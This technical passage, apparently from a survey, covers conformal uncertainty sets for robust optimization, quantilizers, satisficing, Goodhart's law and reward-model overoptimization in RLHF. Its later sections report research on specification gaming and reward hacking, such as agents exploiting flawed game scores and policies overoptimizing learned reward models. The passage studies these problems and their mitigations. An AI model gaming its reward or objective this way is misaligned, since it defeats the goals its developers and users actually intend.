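In the example, 19 scores divide the line into 20 intervals, and the new score is equally likely to fall in each. Eighteen of the intervals lie below the 18th smallest score, so the new score has exactly a 90% chance of falling below it. The chance of falling below the 17th smallest is only 85%.

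The proof doesn't assume that the model is accurate. A poor model has larger errors, so its uncertainty set is larger. But the model and the score have to be fixed before calibration. If the analyst had trained the model on the calibration cases, its errors on them would tend to be smaller than its error on the new case, and the possible ranks of the new case's error would no longer be equally likely.

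The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new cases. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this average with coverage for the sample the analyst actually drew. With 19 independent scores, the threshold's true coverage is below 90% in 42% of samples and below 80% in 8%. An analyst may want 95% confidence that true coverage is at least 90%. Even with the largest of n scores as the threshold, true coverage is below 90% with probability 0.9<sup>n</sup>, which is 13.5% for 19 scores. Reducing that probability to below 5% takes at least 29 scores.

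### What coverage implies for the promised value

As with any high-coverage set, the guarantee holds for every decision at once, including the one the optimizer picks. So with probability at least 1 − α, the realized value is no lower than the guaranteed value. Bao, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this property marginal robustness in *Optimal Model Selection for Conformalized Robust Optimization*.

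Coverage does not limit the size of the shortfall when the set misses the true y, and it does not ensure a good decision. For example, a rule that ignores the data and returns all possible values with probability 90%, and a single arbitrary point otherwise, has at least 90% coverage but is useless.

Calibration compares forecasts with realized outcomes, so a conformal set allows for unpredictable variation in outcomes as well as error in the estimated expected values. A set that covers only the true expected values can be smaller.

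### Sizing the box in the three-project example

Suppose the investor has records of 19 earlier rounds with three projects each, and knows what every project returned. Write v<sub>i</sub> for a project's estimate, s<sub>i</sub> for its standard error and r<sub>i</sub> for its return. The score of a round is its largest standardized error,

max<sub>i</sub> |r<sub>i</sub> − v<sub>i</sub>|/s<sub>i</sub>,

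and the threshold is the k of the box set. If the 18th smallest score is 2.1, the worst-case returns are 10 − 2.1 = 7.9 for A, 12 − 8.4 = 3.6 for B and 14 − 16.8 = −2.8 for C. The investor puts everything in A and can promise 7.9.

If the errors are normal with the stated standard errors, the exact 90% threshold is 2.11. If every true standard error is twice the stated one, the scores double and the box automatically grows to the right size. The correction is cruder if only C's stated standard error is half its true value, because the threshold then rises to about 3.3 and lowers the promise for A to 6.7, even though A's standard error was right.

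Each further point of coverage reduces the guaranteed value by more than the one before. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) shows that the rate of this reduction equals the guaranteed value lost per unit of threshold, divided by the density of scores near the threshold. High scores are rare, so the density falls in the tail. With normal errors, the guaranteed value for A is 7.89 at 90% coverage, 7.61 at 95% and 7.07 at 99%.

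Most investors never learn what their rejected projects would have returned, so they can't compute these scores. They can instead score each past round by the chosen project's estimate minus its realized return. If they always chose the highest estimate, the 18th smallest of 19 such scores gives a valid 90% bound on the disappointment from the next choice. But an investor who responds to the bound by switching to another project loses the guarantee, because every past score came from choosing the highest estimate.

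### Choosing the shape

The score determines the shape of the set. A score equal to the largest unscaled error produces a box of equal width in every direction, which would leave the investor's nominal solution unchanged.

Chancellor Johnstone and Bruce Cox used ellipsoids in 2021. If Σ is an estimated covariance matrix of the errors and ŷ the forecast, the score is

√((y − ŷ)<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>(y − ŷ)).

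In the three-project example with normal errors, the 90% threshold for this score is 2.50. The investor then puts 86% in A, 10% in B and 4% in C, and can promise 7.86, almost the same as with the box.

In 2023, Sun, Liu and Li built their sets from a model's residuals, which are its past forecast errors. One refinement is to fit a second model that predicts the size of the error in each context, and to calibrate the ratio of actual to predicted error. The set can then be small on an ordinary Tuesday and large before a holiday. This helps only if the second model predicts errors well. Zhao and colleagues found, in tests that included inventory planning for an online grocer, that such scaling can do harm when the second model mostly adds noise, and that an accurate forecast should come first.

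Patel, Rayan and Tewari proposed a more flexible shape in 2024. A generative model draws several scenarios for y, and the score is the distance from the true y to the nearest scenario, so the set is a union of balls centred on the scenarios. Suppose one of two roads will be closed but we don't know which, so the travel times will be close to either (20, 60) or (60, 20) minutes. A box that contains both possibilities also contains (60, 60), so splitting the traffic appears to have no benefit. With a small ball around each possibility instead, an even split has a worst-case average travel time of about 40 minutes.

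### Learning the shape from the decision problem

The best shape for the set depends on which errors harm the investor. The investor loses nothing when a project returns more than expected, so the score could count only overestimates, max<sub>i</sub> (v<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>)/s<sub>i</sub>. The 90% threshold under normal errors then falls from 2.11 to 1.82, and the guarantee for A rises from 7.89 to 8.18. This set gives a better guarantee than the box even though it has no upper limits and therefore has infinite volume.

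Yeh and colleagues train a neural network to produce convex sets that lead to good decisions. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, learn sets with flat faces instead. Their score is

max<sub>m</sub> (w<sub>m</sub><sup>T</sup>(y − ŷ) + b<sub>m</sub>),

where each pair w<sub>m</sub>, b<sub>m</sub> defines one face. They choose the faces that minimize the average worst-case loss of the resulting robust decisions, recomputing the threshold for each choice. Then they throw that threshold away and calibrate a new one on fresh data.

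The recalibration needs fresh data because faces that fit one sample especially well have low scores on that sample, which makes its threshold too small for new cases. When Chen and colleagues skipped the recalibration, coverage could fall below the 90% target. When they recalibrated, coverage was close to 90% and the decisions were hardly worse.

Their method had the lowest or nearly the lowest worst-case cost among methods with valid coverage. They also trained sets to minimize their volume. Those sets were often smaller but did not consistently lower the cost or the regret, which is what one would expect from the example of the investor's one-sided set.

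Learning the faces exactly is slow. On the simulated linear problem, a commercial solver with a 30-minute limit proved optimality in only 3 of 20 runs, so the other runs used an approximate method. Chen and colleagues' error bound favors using more data for learning than for recalibration, but in their tests, coverage became unstable when too few cases were left for recalibration.

### Why choosing a model after calibration can void the guarantee

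An analyst may have several predictive models, each with its own valid conformal set, and want the one that leads to the best decisions. Choosing among them with the calibration data brings back the optimizer's curse. Suppose 20 models are equally good, have independent errors, and each get 19 calibration scores. If the analyst keeps the model with the smallest threshold, average coverage is about 75% instead of 90%, because the smallest threshold is probably low partly by chance.

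Bao and colleagues choose among models by decision quality instead of set size and offer two procedures. The faster one calibrates every model, computes the robust decision each would have produced in every past case, and keeps the model with the lowest average loss. Coverage can then fall below its target by an amount of order √(log M/n) for M models and n cases. With 20 models and 1,000 cases, their bound on the shortfall is about 5 percentage points.

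The exact procedure treats the new case like the past cases. For each possible value of y, the analyst adds the new case to the data with that value, recalibrates every model and repeats the selection. The final set includes the value if its score under the selected model passes the threshold. When the trial value is correct, the new case influences the selection in the same way as any past case, so the scores are exchangeable and the original proof applies. This works well if y has a few possible values, such as diagnoses, but a continuous y requires an approximation or a search over many values.

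Splitting the data is simpler. The analyst selects a model on one part and calibrates it on another, which leaves fewer cases for each step.

### The case for prediction sets

Kiyani, Pappas, Roth and Hassani argued in 2025 that the right set contains all the information a certain kind of risk-averse decision-maker needs, even though it leaves out the probabilities of the values inside it. This decision-maker wants the highest value they can promise with, say, 90% probability.

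Suppose a rule picks an action a(z) and gives a lower bound t(z) on its value, and the bound holds at least 90% of the time. Let C(z) be the set of every y for which a(z) is worth at least t(z). The true y lies in C(z) exactly when the bound holds, so the set has at least 90% coverage. The action with the best worst case over C(z) is worth at least t(z) for every y in the set, because a(z) already is. So no rule of this kind can give a higher bound than worst-case optimization over a suitable prediction set, and finding the best bound reduces to finding the best set. That set depends on the distribution of y in each context, which has to come from a model.

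The argument holds only for people with this kind of risk aversion. Someone who wants the highest expected value needs probabilities, and would use the posterior means in the three-project example. A 90% guarantee also ignores how bad the other 10% can be. An option that pays 10 with probability 0.91 and loses 1,000 otherwise has a 90% guarantee of 10, so it ranks above a certain 9, even though few cautious people would choose it.

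### Calibrating regret instead of forecast errors

A forecast error matters only if it changes the decision. If C's true return is 30 instead of 14, the investor who chose C made a large forecast error but still chose correctly. *Beyond Prediction Residuals* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026), a second paper from the grocery study's researchers, addresses this problem with Conformal Regret Sets, which calibrate the regret of the decision.

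The obvious score is the regret of the nominal solution. With probability 1 − α, that regret will be at most the conformal threshold η on a new case. But the set of all parameter values for which the nominal solution's regret is at most η is useless for finding a better decision. In the three-project example, it contains every case in which A and B return 0 and C returns some positive amount t, because the nominal solution, C, then has no regret. Putting everything in A has regret t, which can be arbitrarily large. Every other alternative to C has unlimited worst-case regret for the same reason, so the robust problem always returns the nominal solution. Zhao and colleagues prove that this happens for linear problems in general, unless the analyst adds outside limits on the parameters.

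Their remedy is a score called SPO+, which other researchers invented as a training loss. Write c for the true costs, ĉ for the forecast, and x*(c) for the decision that minimizes cost c. The score is

max<sub>x</sub> (c − 2ĉ)<sup>T</sup>x + (2ĉ − c)<sup>T</sup>x*(c).

The maximum is at least the value at x = x*(ĉ), the nominal solution. Substituting that and rearranging gives

score ≥ regret + 2(ĉ<sup>T</sup>x*(c) − ĉ<sup>T</sup>x*(ĉ)).

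The bracketed term is how much worse the hindsight-best decision looked than the nominal one under the forecast. It is never negative, so a bound on the score also bounds the regret.

The inequality also implies that if the score is at most η, the hindsight-best decision can have looked at most η/2 worse than the nominal solution, so the analyst can ignore every decision with a larger gap. Under the same bound on the score, if the nominal solution's closest competitor looked worse by Γ, the nominal solution's regret is at most η − 2Γ, or zero if that is negative.

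In the three-project example, B looks worse than C by 2, so a threshold of 20 limits C's regret to 16. The set now allows C to beat A by at most 28, where before there was no limit. The division with the smallest worst-case regret puts 13% in A, 33% in B and 53% in C, and limits regret to 11.7. Its expected return under the prior is 9.11, better than C's 8.74 but well below A's 9.80. The regret set protects against forecast errors but still treats C's noisy estimate and A's precise one as equally reliable.

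Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a knapsack problem, in which a planner with a limited budget buys fractions of 20 items whose values a model must predict. They used 5,000 cases for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing, with a 90% target.

| Method | Average regret | 95% quantile of regret | Average of the worst 5% | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal solution | 7.6 | 38.7 | 60.6 | 0% |
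| Regret set, any feasible decision | 11.1 | 35.1 | 52.6 | 99% |
| Regret set, corner solutions only | 7.8 | 39.0 | 61.8 | 10% |
| Box scaled by predicted error | 8.8 | 40.7 | 64.4 | 28% |
| Ball around the forecast | 20.0 | 57.1 | 77.0 | 96% |
| Ellipsoid from similar past cases | 624 | 1,375 | 1,682 | 100% |

The regret set lowered the 95% quantile by 9.1% and the average of the worst 5% by 13.1%, but it raised average regret by 46%. It did worse than the nominal solution up to about the 94th percentile and better beyond that. Restricting the search to corner solutions, which buy all or none of nearly every item, gave slightly worse results than the nominal solution on all three measures. The average of the worst 5% is based on only 25 test cases from a single split of the data, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

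The last three methods in the table minimize worst-case cost, which puts them at a disadvantage in a comparison of regret. When Zhao and colleagues gave the other sets the same regret criterion, both regret-set methods still did better. The regret set also gave tighter guarantees. On smaller problems with eight items, its median bound on regret was 1.4, compared with 30.1 for the ball, which had about the same coverage.

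The method is practical even when there are many corner solutions. The 20-item problems averaged over a million corners, but only about 45 were close enough to the nominal solution to matter, and each case took about two seconds. The shortcut that certifies zero regret without further work applied in 31% of the small problems and under 1% of the large ones.

A second test used records of solar installations to decide which of four electrical substations to upgrade. Over 96 months, the regret set lowered the average of the worst 5% of regrets by 33.7% and raised average regret by 1.7%. But it split the budget almost equally among the four substations every month, and an ordinary ball did nearly as well. An equal split needs no calibration, so this result is weak evidence for the regret set.

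### Conformal calibration of a Wasserstein radius

The rank argument can also set the radius of a Wasserstein ball. Guo treats each past decision problem as one calibration case. One model forecasts the distribution of outcomes, and another forecasts how far that distribution will be from the true one. The score is the actual distance minus the forecast distance. For a new problem, the radius is the forecast distance plus the j-th smallest score, so the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α.

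A researcher can know the true distribution in a simulation, but nobody observes it in a real problem, so an analyst has to use later observations to estimate the distance. If that estimate is too small with probability γ, the guarantee weakens to 1 − α − γ. The method also needs many past problems that are exchangeable with the new one, whereas ordinary conformal prediction needs only many past outcomes.

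Guo's simulations show that better calibration may not improve decisions much. In 25,000 stocking problems with a 95% coverage target, the calibrated ball around the fitted forecast contained the true distribution 95.5% of the time. Its average regret was 1.22, the same as with any other radius, because in this problem the radius changes only the guaranteed value and not the order quantity. A ball around the raw data contained the true distribution only 91.1% of the time, but its average regret was 0.68 because the raw data were a better center than the fitted forecast.

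In 4,000 simulated portfolio problems, calibration raised coverage from 81% to 95% and left average regret unchanged. Balls around the raw data never contained the true distribution by Guo's approximate measure of distance, but their guaranteed values held every time. Calibrating for containment may therefore add protection the decision doesn't need.

### Large sets in high dimension

Conformal sets become very cautious when y has many components, because one set has to cover all of them at once. Suppose 100 estimates have independent normal errors with a standard error of 1, and an investor divides the budget equally among the projects. If this division were fixed in advance, lowering the modeled return by 0.13 would give a 90% guarantee. A 90% ellipsoid lowers it by 1.09 and a 90% box by 3.28. Some of this extra caution is justified because the optimizer chooses the division after seeing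 the estimates, but the box and the ellipsoid are also cautious because their guarantees cover divisions that nobody would consider.

Chen and colleagues found that the volume of their learned sets also increased with the dimension, while coverage stayed near 90%. Adding faces in proportion to the dimension limited the increase without raising the worst-case cost.

### Poor coverage in some contexts

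A set with 90% coverage overall may cover 99% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. The optimizer's curse makes this uneven coverage worse, because the estimates most likely to be chosen are also the most likely to be too high. In the three-project example, suppose B's estimate were 20 instead of 12. With k = 2.1, B would have the best worst case, 20 − 8.4 = 11.6, so the investor would put everything in B. Under the prior, B has only a 62% chance of returning that much. The box still has 90% coverage overall, because B's estimate is that high in fewer than 1% of rounds.

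The investor can combine shrinkage with conformal prediction by centering the box on the posterior means and measuring errors in posterior standard deviations. Calibration on past rounds guarantees 90% coverage on average, even if the prior is wrong. If the prior is right, coverage is 90% for every set of estimates, and the promise for A is 7.80, hardly lower than before.

Without assumptions about the distribution, a method can guarantee coverage in every context only by returning sets too large to be informative. Bao and colleagues therefore settle for a guarantee that holds approximately with enough data. They give more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, both in setting the threshold and in selecting the model. Similar cases are scarce when there are many features. With n past cases and d features, the error shrinks roughly like n<sup>−1/(d+2)</sup>, so halving it with ten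 features takes about 4,000 times as much data.

### Shifted data

Exchangeability fails when conditions change, and coverage can then fall far below its target. Guo calibrated Wasserstein balls around a neural network's forecasts, with a target coverage of 95%. Approximate coverage was 94.7% on new problems similar to the old ones and 76.2% when a feature took higher values than any in the training data. When the network's assumptions were wrong for the new problems, coverage fell to 19.4%.

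If the new conditions raise scores by at most a known amount, adding that amount to the threshold restores the guarantee, much as enlarging a Wasserstein ball does. Long and colleagues extend this idea to other kinds of shift.

Another approach is to keep adjusting the threshold as results arrive, raising it after a miss and lowering it slightly after a success. In a simulated sequence of 1,500 steps with an abrupt change, Guo found that a fixed threshold covered 59.3% of outcomes, while an adaptive one covered 94.9% and took 123 steps to recover from the change. This approach requires frequent decisions with quick feedback, so a company that builds one factory every ten years would have too few results to adjust the threshold usefully.

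## Optimizing less hard with quantilizers and satisficing

Shrinkage, uncertainty sets and conformal calibration all need some description of the errors, such as a prior, a standard error or a record of past errors, so they help little with a harm that the model leaves out and nobody has measured. Mild optimization can still help, because a less thorough search is less likely to end at an option where the model is badly wrong.

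### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, turned this idea into an exact rule called a quantilizer, which takes a fraction q and a trusted base distribution γ over actions. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, suggests weighting each action by how likely a person is to take it.

The quantilizer ranks the actions by modeled value and draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution γ. Each action a entirely in that fraction has probability γ(a)/q, an action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability, and all others have probability zero. With q = 1, the quantilizer reproduces γ. As q approaches zero, it becomes ordinary maximization over the actions with positive probability under γ.

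Suppose an action's true value is U(a) − c(a), where U is its modeled value and c is a hidden cost that is never negative. Write p(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Since p(a) is at most γ(a)/q for every action,

Σ p(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. If human traders have a one in a million chance of causing a market crash, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of their actions has at most a one in 10,000 chance. A maximizer has no such limit, because it may always choose an action that people almost never take. Keeping the best of n random draws, which developers of language models call best-of-n sampling, has the same bound with n in place of 1/q.

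### Why a quantilizer has the best guarantee

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is a robust solution, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a short proof. Suppose the decision-maker knows only that the hidden cost is never negative and averages at most h under the base distribution. The uncertainty set then contains every cost function that meets these two conditions.

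Take any rule p for choosing actions, and let m be the largest value of p(a)/γ(a). The worst cost function puts the whole cost on the action with that ratio. A cost of h/γ(a) on this action and zero on all others averages h under the base distribution and mh under the rule. No other cost function in the set is worse, because p(a) never exceeds mγ(a). The rule therefore guarantees an expected value of

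Σ p(a)U(a) − mh.

Among rules with the same m, the one with the highest modeled value assigns each action the maximum probability mγ(a), starting with the best action, until the total reaches 1. That rule is the quantilizer with q = 1/m, so some quantilizer always has the best guarantee.

A rule has no guarantee if it gives positive probability to an action whose base probability is zero. When actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, every method that settles on a single action therefore lacks a guarantee. Carey points out that this includes maximizing modeled value minus a penalty for departing from human behavior.

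### Choosing the fraction q

Suppose a program picks production schedules for a factory, and the base distribution is the schedules that the factory's human planners would draw up. The modeled profits of these schedules are normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The model leaves out machine wear, which costs 1 on average under human schedules.

| Fraction q | Average modeled profit | Upper limit on average hidden cost | Guaranteed average profit |
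|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 1 | 99.0 |
| 0.5 | 108.0 | 2 | 106.0 |
| 0.2 | 114.0 | 5 | 109.0 |
| 0.1 | 117.5 | 10 | 107.5 |
| 0.01 | 126.7 | 100 | 26.7 |
| 0.001 | 133.7 | 1,000 | −866.3 |

The guarantee peaks at 109.0, when q is about 18%. There, the guarantee equals the modeled profit of the worst schedule that still qualifies, because admitting slightly more schedules raises it only if their modeled profit is higher than the guarantee. If the hidden cost averaged 0.1 instead of 1, the best q would be about 2.6%.

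The choice of q therefore depends on h. The planners can estimate h by averaging modeled profit minus realized profit over past human schedules. This average excludes any cost too rare or too slow to appear in the records.

### When imitation or plain optimization is safer

The proof assumes that whatever the model leaves out can only make an action worse, or at least can improve it only by a limited amount. Carey shows that the best rule changes under other assumptions. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximization. A quantilizer does worse because a good average under the base distribution may come from large hidden benefits in actions it never takes. If neither losses nor benefits have a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

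Carey also tested quantilizers on three video games, each with a flawed score to maximize. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley but scored points for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball player could score many points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of human games.

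In all three games, the program that maximized the flawed score did badly on the true objective, and the quantilizers beat it. Compared with imitating all the human games, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. Pinball was the only game that met the conditions for the guarantee, so the theory did not predict where quantilizing would help. The quantilizers were also only approximate, because they learned from a limited number of games.

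Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, assume instead that the observed reward is wrong in only a few situations. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, a share ε of situations have a false reward, and good situations are common. Specifically, at least a share 1 − δ of situations have a reward of δ or more, for every δ. An agent that picks at random among those lands on a false one with probability at most ε/(1 − δ), so its average true reward is at least

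δ(1 − ε/(1 − δ)).

This is largest at δ = 1 − √ε, where it equals (1 − √ε)<sup>2</sup>. If 0.1% of situations have a false reward, the agent's regret is at most about 0.06, while an agent that maximizes the observed reward can have a regret close to 1. Everitt and colleagues note that randomizing would not help if the false rewards were scattered at random. It helps because an optimizer selects high rewards, and the false ones are often the highest.

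### The three-project example

With a uniform base distribution and q = 2/3, a quantilizer picks B or C with equal probability. The modeled value is 13, but the expected value under the prior is (9.44 + 8.74)/2 = 9.09. Choosing among all three projects at random would give 9.33, and shrinkage gives 9.80. The quantilizer discards A because its estimate is the lowest, even though that estimate is by far the most reliable.

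These particular estimates are unfavorable to the method. Over many sets of three projects drawn from the prior, the same quantilizer earns 8.68 on average, compared with 8 for choosing at random, 9.36 for choosing the highest estimate and 9.69 for shrinkage. Its expected disappointment is 1.8, half that of choosing the highest estimate, but its gain over choosing at random is also half as large.

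Quantilizing is therefore a poor remedy for sampling noise of a known size. It is better suited to protecting against costs that no one has modeled, and the investor can combine it with shrinkage by ranking the projects by their posterior means. With q = 2/3, the investor then picks A or B at random and expects 9.62, which is 0.18 less than from A alone. In return, the limit on hidden costs falls from 3 times the base average to 1.5 times.

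### Satisficing and robust satisficing

Herbert Simon's 1956 idea of satisficing is to accept an option that meets a target instead of searching for the best one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) models a satisficer as an agent that takes a random acceptable action. This agent is a quantilizer whose q is the probability that an action drawn from the base distribution meets the target.

Nothing limits the hidden harm a satisficer can do if it may take any acceptable action. MIRI notes the objection that it might build a maximizer, since maximizing is an effective way to meet a target. A quantilizer is unlikely to build one if its base distribution gives that action a very low probability.

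Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, use a target in a different way. Their method picks the decision whose expected value falls short of the target most slowly as the true distribution moves away from the data. For a target T, it solves

minimize k subject to E<sub>Q</sub>[f(x, ξ)] ≥ T − k·d(Q, P̂) for every distribution Q,

where P̂ is the empirical distribution and d is usually the Wasserstein distance. The number k is the decision's fragility, the largest shortfall per unit of distance. According to Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, Long, Sim and Zhou suggest setting the target a chosen percentage worse than the best sample average. Ma, Long and Lu (2026), in *From Optimization to Satisficing*, propose a robust satisficing method for a seller who has a revenue target and is unsure what buyers will pay.

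In the three-project example, the fragility of a division is √(x<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> + 16x<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup> + 64x<sub>C</sub><sup>2</sup>) when distance is measured in standard errors. The investor picks the least fragile division whose modeled value reaches the target.

| Target | Share in A | Share in B | Share in C | Fragility | Matching radius | Expected value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
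| 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8.00 | 0–0.25 | 8.74 |
| 13 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.47 | 0.37 | 9.09 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.84 | 0.73 | 9.36 |
| 11 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 9.58 |

Unlike a quantilizer, this method uses the unequal errors. It gives the same divisions as a Wasserstein ball with the matching radius. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for conformal sets when only the objective is uncertain, under standard conditions. They also show that fragility is the guaranteed value lost per unit of extra radius.

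Where this equivalence holds, robust satisficing cannot produce better decisions than a well-chosen radius. But a target may be easier to choose, because a manager can say what loss of modeled profit is acceptable, while few people have a feel for distances between distributions. Decisions can also be less sensitive to the target than to the radius. Lowering the target from 12 to 11 moves 37% of the budget into A, and raising the radius by only 0.14 has the same effect. Li and colleagues also found robust satisficing less sensitive to its setting than distributionally robust optimization. In their experiments, it outperformed sample average approximation when data were scarce or conditions had changed.

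The guaranteed value is below the target by the fragility times the distance between the data and the truth. With a target of 11, a fragility of 1.55 and a typical combined error of 1.73, this is 11 − 1.55 × 1.73 = 8.3.

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011) presents an earlier version of the idea, which treats the target as a minimum acceptable result and looks for the decision that tolerates the most error before falling below it. The paper recommends this standard when nobody can give meaningful probabilities. If the investor needs at least 9, putting everything in A tolerates an error of 1 in the rescaled distance, while putting 79% in A, 15% in B and 6% in C tolerates 1.40. But this comparison still uses the standard errors to put errors in different projects on the same scale, so it does not avoid probabilities altogether.

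### When searching harder is useless or harmful

How strict a cutoff should be depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose half the options in a large pool have a true value of 1 and the other half 0. Someone measures each option with an independent error and keeps those whose measured value reaches a cutoff m. The odds that a kept option is good are

P(error ≥ m − 1) / P(error ≥ m).

The table compares a normal error with standard deviation 1, an exponential error with mean 1, and a power-law error that exceeds x with probability 1/x<sup>3</sup> for x above 1.

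| Cutoff | Good options kept, normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |

A normal error of 10 is far rarer than one of 9, so a very high measurement is strong evidence of a good option. With exponential errors, each unit increase in size makes an error rarer by the same factor, and a stricter cutoff doesn't help. A power-law error above 10 is almost as common as one above 9, so a very high measurement is weak evidence about the option, and a strict cutoff does worse than a moderate one. The power-law error has the smallest variance of the three, so the variance alone doesn't reveal this problem.

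El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved results of this kind for several distributions in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). They call the useless case "weak" Goodhart and the harmful case "strong" Goodhart. When true values also follow a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If true values have the heavier tail, searching harder keeps finding better options.

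*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if errors are independent and their tail is heavy enough compared with that of the true value, the expected true value of the selected options returns to the average of the base distribution as the search becomes extreme. The search then loses the benefit of selection, but on average it does no worse than a random choice from that distribution.

Dependence between errors and true values can remove this limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which every option's errors average zero and have the same variance, but the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. The expected true value then falls without bound as the search gets stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give an example in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* in which large errors tend to occur where true values are small, and selection drives the expected true value to its minimum.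 They also show that when errors and true values are both normal and the true values vary more, the true value still rises despite dependence.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the measure and the goal have correlation ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ<sup>2</sup> − 1) may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, this limit is the top 14%, and lowering it to the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal, their limit for a correlation of 0.99 is about 2 in 100 billion. Choosing q therefore requires some knowledge of the tail as well as the correlation, and the tail is hard to estimate because extreme errors are rare.

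Their simulation of a recommender system shows that optimizing a measure can give a poor result even when the measure correlates well with the true goal. The measure underestimated how much users' tastes shift toward what they have already seen, but its correlation with true satisfaction was 0.8. Of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one with the best measured score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score available was 56,539.

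### Dependence on the base distribution

A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. If ordinary actions already have high expected harm, a bound of 1/q times that harm offers little protection. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. The harms and benefits may cancel on average under the base distribution, but a quantilizer can increase the harms without increasing the benefits.

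How an analyst lists the options also matters. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that samples from whole plans instead of situations. If many plans lead to a situation with a false reward, most of the high-scoring plans may exploit that error, so choosing among them at random gives little protection.

### Repeated decisions

The bound can weaken quickly when a quantilizer makes many decisions. Suppose it makes ten yes-or-no decisions, each with a fair coin as the base distribution and q equal to one half. It then always picks the answer with the higher modeled value, which gives a sequence of answers that the base distribution would produce with probability 1/1,024. If only that sequence incurs the hidden cost, the expected cost is 1,024 times what it would be under the base distribution.

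If each decision has a separate hidden cost, the total stays within twice the base level. Applying the quantilizer once to the whole sequence also restores the bound, but this requires a trustworthy base distribution over complete plans and, with q at one half, accepts half of those plans.

### Problems that only the best actions solve

The inequality that limits hidden costs also limits benefits. Suppose one combination in a million opens a safe, and the base distribution tries combinations at random. Even if the model identifies the right one, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 opens the safe only one time in 10,000. Lowering q to one in a million would open it every time but raise the limit on hidden costs to a million times the base level. Quantilizers therefore suit problems where many ordinary actions are nearly as good as the best one. A better base distribution, such as the actions of a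 skilled locksmith, can improve results more than a smaller q.

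## How the corrections fare on learned reward models

Developers of language models have tried both corrected estimates and milder optimization on the same problem. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward model that scores answers to predict these judgments. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, or use best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. The score is the modeled value, and the answer's actual quality is the realized value.

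In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the gap between a learned reward model's score and the judgments it was trained to predict. They used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of people to provide the judgments for training weaker ones. As optimization moved the language model away from its starting point, the weaker model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They measured this distance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial model, which is log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n sampling.

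Independent, normally distributed errors would not cause such a fall, so the errors must be heavy-tailed or worst among the answers that optimization finds.

### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared several corrections on one benchmark. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters against a reward model that agreed with a separate gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives each method's highest gold score, measured as an improvement over the initial model and averaged over five runs. PPO and GRPO are standard training algorithms.

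| Method | Highest gold score | Divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no correction | 1.20 | 27 |
| GRPO, no correction | 1.27 | 39 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 33 |
| Ensemble average minus a disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 36 |
| Best worst-case value | 0.79 | 33 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32 |

Only the regret method beat training without a correction, and a cruder version of it reached just 1.17.

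Both robust methods allow the scores of the possible answers to be wrong by a total of δ. Write r<sub>i</sub> for the score of answer i and π<sub>i</sub> for the probability that the language model gives it. The value method maximizes

Σ π<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub> − δ max<sub>i</sub> π<sub>i</sub>,

and the regret method maximizes

Σ π<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub> − max<sub>i</sub> (r<sub>i</sub> − δπ<sub>i</sub>).

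The value method's penalty depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which answer gets the most. With scores of 14, 12 and 10 and δ = 4, the value method splits the probability equally between the two highest-scoring answers, while the regret method puts 75% on the highest and 25% on the next. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, the regret method's true value is at least as high as the value method's. The regret criterion did badly in the three-project example because the ranking was wrong, with the noisiest estimate on top.

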